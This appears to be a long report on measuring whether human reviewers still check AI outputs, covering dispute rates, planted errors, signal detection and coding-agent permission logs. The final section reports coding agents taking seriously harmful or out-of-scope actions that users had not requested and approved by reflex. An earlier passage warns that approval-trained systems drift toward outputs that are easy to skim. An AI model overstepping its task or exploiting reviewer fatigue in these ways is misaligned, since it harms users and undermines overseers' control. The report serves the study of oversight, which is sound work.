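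The two annotators settled their disagreements to produce 100 reference labels for testing the models. The best model matched 83% of the yes-or-no labels. Baumann and colleagues chose a cheaper model, Qwen3.5-9B, which matched 79% of the yes-or-no labels and 67% when all four labels were used. The annotators agreed with each other considerably more often than this model matched their final labels.

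An accuracy of 79% may be good enough when about half of all messages are pushback, as in SWE-chat, but it causes serious trouble when disputes are rare. Let s be the share of real disputes that the model labels as disputes, and t the share of other messages that it correctly leaves out. If the true dispute rate is D, the model reports

D × s + (1 − D) × (1 − t).

Suppose s and t are both 79% and the true rate among the insurer's messages falls from 8% to 4%. The reported rate falls only from 25.6% to 23.3%, because most of the messages labelled as disputes are not disputes, so a manager would hardly notice that disputes had halved. The analyst can recover the true rate by subtracting 1 − t from the reported rate and dividing the result by s + t − 1, but only with good estimates of s and t.

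These estimates should be made separately for newcomers and veterans. If veterans write "no, floor" where newcomers write two polite sentences, a model may miss more of the veterans' disputes, which could make disputes appear to decline with experience even if they don't.

Another safeguard is to require several models to agree on a label. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) labelled 1,339 reported AI incidents and counted an incident as overreliance only if three models agreed. This reduces false alarms but misses any case that one of the models fails to recognise.

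### When a question counts as pushback

Any classifier of pushback needs a definition of it, and definitions differ most in how they treat questions. SWE-chat gives "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message that is not pushback. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) also excludes requests for an explanation, but it counts a question as a correction if it doubts a choice the agent made or points out a case the agent's answer doesn't cover.

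The table applies both definitions to messages a claims reviewer might write.

| Message | SWE-chat | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|
| "You misread the invoice." | Pushback | Pushback |
| "Why does the floor count as old?" | Not pushback | Not pushback, if she only wants an explanation |
| "Doesn't the photograph show fresh damage?" | Unclear, since questions normally don't count | Pushback |
| "The plumber has just told me the floor was new, so redo it." | Pushback, because she supplies missing context | Not pushback, because the AI couldn't have known |

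Counting doubtful questions as disputes can reverse a trend. Suppose newcomers write 40 explicit corrections and 70 doubtful questions per 1,000 outputs, while veterans write 60 corrections and 20 doubtful questions. The dispute rate rises with experience from 4% to 6% if only corrections count, but falls from 11% to 8% if doubtful questions count too.

*SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, counts explicit corrections and gives softer nudges a small weight. Giving doubtful questions a weight of a quarter would raise the rate in the example from 5.75% to 6.5%.

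An insurer can avoid the problem by giving doubtful questions their own label and reporting the rate both with and without them. When analysing recorded sessions, Kim and colleagues similarly separate questioning the agent's work from asking questions to understand it.

### Changes in people and changes in the team

A team's dispute rate can fall although nobody has changed. Suppose newcomers dispute 12% of outputs and veterans 4%, and everyone reviews the same number. If v is the share of veterans, the team's rate is

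v × 4% + (1 − v) × 12%.

The rate is 8% when half of the team are veterans and 6% when three quarters are. A manager who sees only the total might conclude that reviewers are growing careless, when the insurer has just hired fewer people. The analyst can remove this effect by calculating the rate for both periods with the same mix of newcomers and veterans. With half of each, the rate is 8% in both periods.

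Veterans may also dispute less than newcomers because frequent disputers leave, rather than because people dispute less with experience. For example, three newcomers might dispute 20%, 12% and 4% of outputs, an average of 12%. If the first two get tired of arguing with the system and leave, and the third still disputes 4% as a veteran, the average falls to 4%.

To find out whether individuals change, the analyst has to compare each person's earlier and later behavior, for example on the first 500 outputs they reviewed and the latest 500. The number of outputs reviewed is usually a better measure of experience than months of employment, because a part-timer may take a year to review what a full-time colleague reviews in a few months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study that measured experience in sessions.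 New users let Claude Code act without approval throughout about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose with experience. Growing trust is one possible reason, but users also set more ambitious tasks and the product improved.

A statistical model can deal with several such influences together. One suitable form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + uᵢ + b × log₂(n) + c × version + d × stakes,

where p is the chance that operator i disputes her nth output. The term uᵢ is an effect for each operator, which captures how readily she disputes in general, and b measures how this changes each time her experience doubles. If b is −0.1, each doubling lowers the odds of a dispute by about 10%. A reviewer who disputed 12% of outputs around her 100th would dispute 7% around her 6,400th, if the version and the stakes stayed the same.

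Such models often treat the operator effects as random draws from a bell curve, which prevents extreme estimates for people with few outputs. This assumes that how readily people dispute is unrelated to how much experience they have, which is false if frequent disputers leave early. In that case, the analyst can estimate a separate constant for each operator, so that b reflects only changes within the same person. But operators who have never disputed anything then contribute nothing to the estimate of b.

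Experience and calendar time are also hard to separate. If an update in June makes the system more accurate, every reviewer disputes less from June onwards while also gaining experience. The model can separate these effects only if reviewers started at different times, so that some were new when the update arrived.

Pooled rates give the most weight to the busiest people. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from a single project, which belongs to the company whose tool records the sessions. Including an operator effect in a statistical model reduces this problem, and calculating a rate for each person before averaging avoids it.

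### When an operator stops disputing

The average dispute rate can fall because everyone disputes a little less or because a few people stop altogether. The analyst can distinguish the two by looking at how many outputs each operator reviewed before her last dispute, although nobody knows at the time which dispute will be the last.

The analyst therefore has to decide how many outputs in a row must go undisputed before a reviewer counts as having stopped disputing. For a reviewer who disputes 4% of outputs, 200 is a safer limit than 75. She has less than a 5% chance of disputing none of the next 75, but over 1,000 outputs she makes about 40 disputes, and a long run without a dispute could follow any of them. The chance of at least one such run of 75 outputs is more than 80%, compared with about 1% for a run of 200. For a reviewer who disputes 12%, a run of about 65 after any one dispute is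 about as unlikely as a run of 200 is for the first reviewer.

Some operators leave, or the log ends, before they stop disputing outputs. Leaving them out would exaggerate how quickly people give up, while assuming they never stop would understate it. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who drop out of studies, counts each person only for as long as the log covers them.

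Suppose two of ten reviewers stop disputing by their 500th output. Another four are still disputing when they leave or their records end, between their 500th and 1,000th outputs. Of the remaining four, two stop at their 1,000th. The estimated share who continue past that point is 8/10 × 2/4 = 40%. Counting the four with incomplete records as continuing would give 60%. The 40% estimate assumes that people who left would have behaved like those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because nobody acted on their objections.

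### Checks that leave no trace

The log doesn't record what reviewers do outside the tool. B opened no files for four of the five claims in the sample but may have phoned the policyholder or asked a colleague. Liu and colleagues recorded when people switched away from the chatbot's window, which suggests they were using another tool but doesn't show what they were looking at.

An analyst can still work out how far off the figures might be. Reviewers opened files for 60% of the outputs they saw, so the share they checked could be as high as 100% if everyone who opens a file uses it. But B decided three of the remaining four claims within 12 seconds, too quickly for a phone call. Unless B called beforehand, the upper limit is 70%.

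Baumann and colleagues use the same approach for sessions their data may have missed. Their average success score is 73.2 out of 100. If missing abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 65.9.

Linking phone records to claim numbers and adding a "checked elsewhere" box would each fill some of the gap. Asking reviewers how carefully they work is less reliable. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were often unaware that their oversight had lapsed.

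### Metrics as targets

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If the insurer expects every reviewer to dispute 8% of outputs, B can reach that rate by correcting some amounts by a few cents. If it rewards opening files, reviewers will open them without reading them.

Managers can also improve the figures by moving easy claims to automatic approval. Those claims no longer count as outputs shown, so the dispute rate rises. Without the standing rule in the sample, the same three disputes would have given a rate of 25% instead of 30%.

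Developers can also distort the measure by training the AI system on approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that tired operators quickly approve fluent, confident summaries. If training treats these approvals as successes, the system will produce more outputs that are easy to skim.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends combining metrics with reviews of individual cases. Reading 20 of B's overrides would quickly show whether they correct real errors or make trivial changes.

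### The privacy of monitored workers

A log detailed enough to show that a reviewer has stopped reading also records unrelated behavior, such as how long she takes for lunch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this kind of monitoring but acknowledges that it is workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to open files just to look diligent, so poor privacy also makes the data less reliable.

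A prompt such as "Explain this clause to me again" may embarrass a reviewer more than any dispute rate would, and products differ in whether they export prompts by default. Claude Code's exported records leave out the text of prompts unless someone turns it on. Once an employer turns on the export for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the records always include prompts and the user's email address. Anthropic advises the employer to filter these out if necessary.

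For accountability, Akhtar and Freeman want every intervention recorded under the reviewer's name in a history that nobody can alter. Shahid and colleagues warn that permanent records can conflict with privacy and with limits on how long an organisation may keep data. They suggest keeping sensitive content in a separate encrypted store and putting only a reference to it in the log.

To compare a person's behaviour over time, analysts need a code for that person that stays the same, but they don't need a name. The insurer could give analysts only the codes and keep the list matching codes to names away from line managers. But in a small team where only one person has reviewed more than 6,000 outputs, everybody would still know who B is. Grouping experience into broad bands and reporting results only for several people together would help, though managers would learn less about individuals.

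The programmers in SWE-chat chose to make their logs public, and Baumann and colleagues removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords before releasing the data. An employer could also make detailed logging voluntary, but the reviewers who agree may be the ones who check most carefully.

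## How to tell justified trust from inattention

A falling dispute rate can't show whether reviewers have good reason to trust the system or have stopped looking, because it combines the error rate e, the catch rate h and the false-dispute rate f:

dispute rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The first part counts the wrong outputs that reviewers dispute, and the second counts the correct ones.

### Two explanations for the same fall

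Suppose the insurer's reviewers dispute 7.8% of outputs in month one and 3.5% in month six. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Month one | Month six, better AI | Month six, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Catch rate (h) | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| False-dispute rate (f) | 2% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Dispute rate | 7.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Errors that pass, per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 5 | 60 |

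The number of logged disputes is the same whether the AI improved or the reviewers stopped looking. At €500 per error, the errors that reviewers miss cost the insurer €2,500 per 1,000 claims in the first case and €30,000 in the second.

The insurer has one equation with three unknowns: the error rate, the catch rate (h) and the false-dispute rate (f). If it can measure h and f some other way, it can calculate the error rate as (dispute rate − f) / (h − f). For the same dispute rate, a catch rate of 75% and a false-dispute rate of 2% give an error rate of 2%, while 25% and 1.6% give 8%.

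### Re-reviewing accepted outputs

The simplest method is to have someone else check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. About 0.5% of accepted outputs are wrong if the AI improved, compared with about 6% if the reviewers stopped checking.

A sample of 100 is usually enough to tell these cases apart. It would contain three or more errors about 95% of the time if reviewers were inattentive, but less than 2% of the time if the AI were better. At €4 per check, the sample costs €400.

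These figures assume that the second reviewer finds every error. If she finds only 60%, she will report about four errors per 100 outputs instead of six. She is more likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistakes if she can see his decision, so the insurer should hide it, and preferably the AI's recommendation too.

She may also object to correct outputs. If she objects to 2% of them, she will flag about 25 of every 1,000 accepted outputs in the better-AI case, and only 5 of those 25 will be wrong. A third person should therefore decide the cases she flags.

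Re-review gives a good estimate of how many errors pass, but a poor estimate of the catch rate when errors are rare. In the better-AI case, reviewers catch 15 errors per 1,000 outputs. The estimated catch rate is 100% if the sample of 100 contains no errors, but 61% if it contains one.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI companies, based on random subsets of AI-generated work. For each defect, the company would note its severity and whether someone found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. Reviewers missed the defects in the last two groups.

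### Planted errors and how many to use

An insurer can directly measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors by planting outputs it knows are wrong. For example, it could take a settled claim whose facts are certain, change the AI's recommendation to include payment for a duplicate invoice, and put the claim in the review queue. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation, the system stops the payment and records a miss.

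The insurer also has to insert claims with recommendations it knows to be correct and count how many the reviewers dispute, because planted errors can't be used to measure the false-dispute rate.

The method also works outside claims departments. A software study showed planted commands to 1,053 testers, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that both their automated monitors and their staff miss.

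The number of planted errors needed depends on how small a change the insurer wants to detect. For a fall from h₁ to h₂, the usual approximation for each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. For a fall from 75% to 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, or about 55 planted errors in each period.

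| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors needed per period |
|---|---|
| 75% to 25% | 12 |
| 75% to 50% | 55 |
| 75% to 65% | 326 |

If 2% of the claims a reviewer sees are planted errors and she handles 120 claims a day, she will see 55 planted errors in about 23 working days. A team reaches 55 sooner, but its combined result doesn't show whose catch rate fell. The team also needs more than 55 if its reviewers differ widely.

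### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used a version of planted errors for decades. A system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the scans of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. Many airports judge individual screeners by their hit rate, the share of planted threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

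*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, but only while the average hit rate stayed below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

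Reliability rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises its reliability to 0.82. Buser and colleagues note that decisions with consequences for an individual require a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. In the last six months of their data, reaching 0.9 would have required 728 projections per screener, and no screener had that many. By then, scores were so high that they barely distinguished one screener from another.

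The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' projection scores. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so a screener who detects 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

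One reason is that some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 projections. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items loose in a tray and 8% for items in bags.

Obvious fakes may distort the scores less than these figures suggest. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, the same researchers found that threats were easier to detect if they lay at an odd angle to the other items (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). They estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without this flaw.

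Familiarity with the test items may be a bigger problem. The average hit rate in the four-year data rose over time, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. An insurer that reuses the same 30 planted claims would face the same uncertainty, and its reviewers might score higher on the tests while catching fewer real errors.

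### Accidental faults

A system fault can show how often reviewers catch errors, just as planted errors do. Suppose a bug doubles the recorded age of every floor for three days, which makes 60 recommendations wrong. If reviewers correct 21 of them, their catch rate for this error is 35%. Researchers used such a fault to study staff at a child-welfare agency whose tool had displayed wrong risk scores.

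The errors are real and nobody expected them, so reviewers could not have recognised a test. But the insurer can't choose when a fault happens or what kind of error it produces. The insurer also can't tell from a single fault whether the catch rate has fallen, because it measures the rate at only one moment.

### Randomised changes in what operators see

Another approach is to hide the AI's recommendation in randomly chosen cases and compare the operator's decisions with and without it. This reveals how much of the agreement between operator and AI comes from seeing the recommendation.

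*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula that scores the risk of missed court dates and new crimes recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation for a random subset of hearings. The judge's decisions matched it in 75.5% of those cases and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge hadn't seen it, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An analyst with only the first figure might have thought the judge usually deferred to the formula.

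Such a trial doesn't show whether people change with experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes staggering access to the AI to test this. Some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at randomly assigned times. Researchers can then compare long-time users with first-time users at any later date.

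In the insurance example, comparing newcomers with long-time users in month six would separate the two explanations, because both groups work with the same AI on the same kinds of claims and so face the same error rate. If the AI improved, both groups should dispute about 3.5% of outputs. If long-time users stopped checking, newcomers should still dispute about 7.8%.

Wang and Baiocchi measure the difference in decision quality between the groups and call it the habituation effect. The term covers any change that comes from repeated use, including learning to use the AI well, so it is broader than habituation in the psychological sense. If the effect is negative, people may have come to follow the AI blindly or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

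They also compare people who lose the AI with people who never had it. If those who lost it make worse decisions, they may have lost some of their own skill.

Few trials are designed to detect such changes. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated use. Trials that show or hide the AI's output case by case, as the Wisconsin trial did, can give biased results if seeing the output in earlier cases affects people's decisions in later cases where it is hidden. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin data found no sign of such an effect, though the test may have been too weak to detect it.

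Staggering access requires many reviewers. A six-month trial with monthly changes has 12 different schedules, so it needs at least 12 reviewers, and even then, one reviewer per schedule would give very imprecise results. The insurer would also have to keep the AI unchanged for the whole trial.

### Sensitivity and bias

Once the insurer knows the catch rate and the false-dispute rate, signal detection theory can separate two reasons for a change. Sensitivity describes how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. Bias describes how much evidence of an error she needs before she disputes. The standard formulas are

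sensitivity (d′) = z(h) − z(f)

bias (also called the criterion) = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and −2.05 for 2%. A higher bias means that the reviewer is more inclined to accept.

| Reviewer | h | f | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one, or month six with a better AI | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
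| Month six, inattentive | 25% | 1.6% | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Equally perceptive but wants more proof | 50% | 0.3% | 2.73 | 1.36 |

The inattentive reviewer has become worse at recognising errors. The reviewer in the last row recognises them as well as before but now needs to be surer before she objects, perhaps because her manager blames her when she wrongly overrides the AI. More training would do little for her, but changing how her manager assigns blame might help.

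The formulas don't work at rates of 0% or 100%, which are common in small samples. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors then has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

Sensitivity is not perfectly independent of bias either. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 screeners to reject bags more readily. Their d′ fell, although only their willingness to reject should have changed. The likely reason is that prohibited items vary in difficulty more than the formula assumes. A measure that allows for this stayed constant:

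dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(h) − s × z(f)]

Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting this measure, with s = 0.5, alongside d′. The inattentive reviewer's score on it falls from 2.15 to 0.50. The score of the reviewer who wants more proof falls to about 1.7, so whether she appears as perceptive as before depends on which measure is used.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI's recommendation were about as accurate as those who worked alone, but they needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their threshold also dropped between the first ten trials and the last ten, while the threshold for people working alone did not. These thresholds are for finding a theme, not for detecting AI errors, and 20 trials are weak evidence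 about months of work.

### When a lower catch rate is justified

A reviewer should demand more evidence of an error when errors become rarer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the threshold that maximises expected value. Leaving out any rewards for correct decisions, it is

(1 − e) / e × (cost of a false dispute / cost of a missed error).

The reviewer should dispute an output if the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. Suppose a false dispute costs €20 and a missed error €500. If the error rate falls from 8% to 2%, the threshold rises from 0.46 to 1.96. A reviewer with the sensitivity in the first row of the table should then catch 87% of errors, down from 95%, because catching the rest would cause too many false disputes.

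Even a collapse in the catch rate can be justified. In the earlier example, a check cost more than it saved once the error rate was below 1%. Reviewers of an AI that accurate could sensibly stop checking, and they would then miss most planted errors. At an error rate of 8%, a check still saves far more than it costs, so the same collapse would suggest inattention. The insurer therefore has to interpret the catch rate together with the error rate and the stakes.

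### Measures of appropriate reliance

A reviewer who follows advice that was 90% likely to be right has made a good decision, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but this definition is too strict for someone who can't know whether the AI is right.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which the person follows the AI after first reaching a different judgement. They exclude cases where the first judgement matched the AI's, because agreement alone isn't evidence of reliance.

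Suppose the reviewer and the AI disagree on 100 claims. Sixty are routine, and the AI is right in 90% of those and she is right in the rest. She has spoken to the plumber about the other 40, and she is right in 75% of those and the AI is right in the rest.

| Strategy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow her own judgement | 36 |
| Always follow the AI | 64 |
| Follow the AI on the 60 routine claims only | 84 |
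| Follow the AI on 80 claims, choosing them as well as possible | 74 |
| What she does: follow it on 50 routine and 30 plumber claims | 61 |

Her reliance level is 80%, above the ideal of 60%. She makes 10 fewer correct decisions as a result (84 − 74), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 13 (74 − 61) by following the AI on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss. Telling her how accurate the AI is might reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, she needs better information about individual claims or more reason to use the information she already has.

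If the AI improves, people should rely on it more, so a claims reviewer at an insurer who follows it more often may be doing the right thing. To find out, the insurer needs a record of her judgement before she sees the AI's output. Entering it takes extra time and may make her think harder than usual, so the insurer might ask for it only on a random sample of claims.

The measure also works better for decisions than for long texts. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people working with a language model may accept part of an answer and reject the rest, and that over several rounds it becomes hard to separate their judgement from the model's.

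### Unknown outcomes and disputed answers

Most of these methods require knowing which outputs were wrong, but sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out. If a judge imposes bail, nobody learns whether the person would have come back to court without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Randomly choosing the hearings in which a judge sees the AI's recommendation can show whether it reduces wrong decisions, but not how many remain. Suppose that, per 1,000 hearings, 150 people released without bail miss a court date when the judge doesn't see the recommendation, and 130 do when the judge sees it. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike, the judge must have imposed bail on 20 more of the people who would otherwise have missed a date. If the judge imposed bail only 10 more times in total, then 10 fewer people received it needlessly, which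 makes 30 fewer wrong decisions overall. In the actual trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

Without randomisation, analysts have to make stronger assumptions. One option in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is to assume that cases with missing outcomes would have turned out like cases with the same known features whose outcomes were recorded. The assumption fails if the decision-maker acted on something that isn't in the record, such as a phone call with the plumber.

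In other cases, experts know all the facts and still disagree. Two may look at the same floor and judge its age differently. The insurer can plant errors only in claims on which several experts independently agree, but the catch rate then applies only to clear errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with fairness, because no system can satisfy all of its several definitions at once.

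Tests that use planted errors may also leave out the kinds that are hardest to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. In the seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may differ from AI reviewers, but an insurer that plants only wrong amounts won't learn whether its staff notice a missing document.

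### Planting errors in live work

A planted error can do harm if no one catches it. The insurer can block payment on a planted claim, but a hospital can't safely rely on a similar block if a nurse might act on a wrong dose before anyone intervenes. It is safer for the hospital to re-review real decisions or test staff on past cases. Planted claims also need a hidden label to keep them out of the accounts and the AI's training data.

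Planting errors can change how reviewers behave. If the real error rate is 2% and another 2% of outputs are planted errors, reviewers encounter errors about twice as often and may become more alert. Airports welcome this effect because they also use projected threats to keep screeners attentive. An insurer that wants to know how reviewers behave without tests should plant fewer errors over a longer period, or rely on re-review. Test feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe after feedback that it contains no projected threat.

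Reviewers should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones. Secret tests could lead them to suspect that any strange output is a trap and to stop reporting real faults.

The insurer also shouldn't punish anyone for a few bad results. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors has about an 8% chance of catching five or fewer out of ten. In a team of 20 equally good reviewers, one or two would probably score that badly by chance.

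A checklist takes less work than such tests, because an auditor can quickly confirm that reviewers have received training on automation bias and that the override button works. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that an organisation could pass a checklist even if its oversight is ineffective. Empirical tests need specialist staff, and their results may not hold in another department or after an update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where a checklist leaves doubts. For the insurer, a sharp fall in the dispute rate would be a good reason to run an empirical test.

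## What the logs of software teams show

Software developers leave more detailed records of their objections than most other operators. Many work with coding agents, AI systems that read and change a project's files and run commands largely by themselves. The agents' logs record every action and reply, and the websites where teams store their code keep each review for years. Researchers have used both to study whether people object less as they gain experience, and the answer depends on which objections they count.

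### Where developers can object

Suppose a developer at the insurer asks a coding agent to let reviewers filter claims by date. The table shows when she and her colleagues can object.

| Moment | What the person sees | How they object |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A readable description of what the agent intends to do | Reject the plan or ask for changes |
| Permission prompt | A request to run a command or change a file | Refuse that action |
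| While the agent works | A running list of its actions | Interrupt it |
| After a turn (all the work that follows one message) | The result | Push back in the next message |
| Pull request (a proposal to add the changes to the team's shared code) | The changes, line by line | Comment, request changes or withhold approval |

There can be far more permission prompts than plans. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical session has about four turns, and each message sets off around 10 actions. Not every action needs permission, but a long task can still produce dozens of prompts.

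Permission prompts also tend to give people the least information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. Previews of changes usually come only with file edits, and readable summaries only with plans.

### How often people refuse a step or a plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

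The two figures alone don't prove this. Most commands are routine, and if only 3% are unwanted, a developer who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97%. Plans probably need changing more often, because people rarely describe everything they want in advance. The refusal rate also depends on whether it is counted per prompt or per session. A developer who refuses 3% of prompts at random has a 78% chance of refusing at least one in a session with 50 prompts.

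The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests that come too often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to approve certain commands automatically. Almost all of them had a rule broad enough to cover practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that people still see.

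Some users turn off approval prompts because they can't judge them anyway. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. A prompt may show a short command that starts a script but not what the script does. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm.

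Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a developer may approve out of fatigue. A tool that learned from such approvals would grant permissions she never meant to give. Refusals are ambiguous too, since a developer may object to one command or to the agent's whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend a separate option for each.

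### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also measured directly how often people catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the command had no effect.

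Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that nobody stays careful when asked to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11%.

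The fall from 17% to 5% may be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the command at random.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they had little reason to read the prompts. Developers working on their own code may catch more. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the planted command was easier to recognise than many real mistakes.

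Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which Claude Code users refuse all prompts, then those who refused 5% of dangerous commands late in a session were barely distinguishing between the two.

The company also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that automated review would become the default for most subscribers, and the same page promotes the feature as a way to get more work done. The company described the experiment too briefly for anyone to repeat it.

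Two other results suggest that the problem isn't limited to paid testers. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose the mode themselves, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan, independent of Anthropic, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

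### From approving steps to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

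Anthropic concludes that people start by approving each of the agent's actions in advance, then with experience let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, so the shares are approximate.

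More interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. A developer who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission or interrupting it, but with automatic approval she can only interrupt it. Suppose three actions per turn need permission and she refuses 3% of them, so that she refuses at least one in about 9% of turns. If she also interrupts 5% of turns, she stops the agent in about 13% of them. If she switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9% of turns, she would stop the agent less often, although the log would show almost twice as many interruptions.

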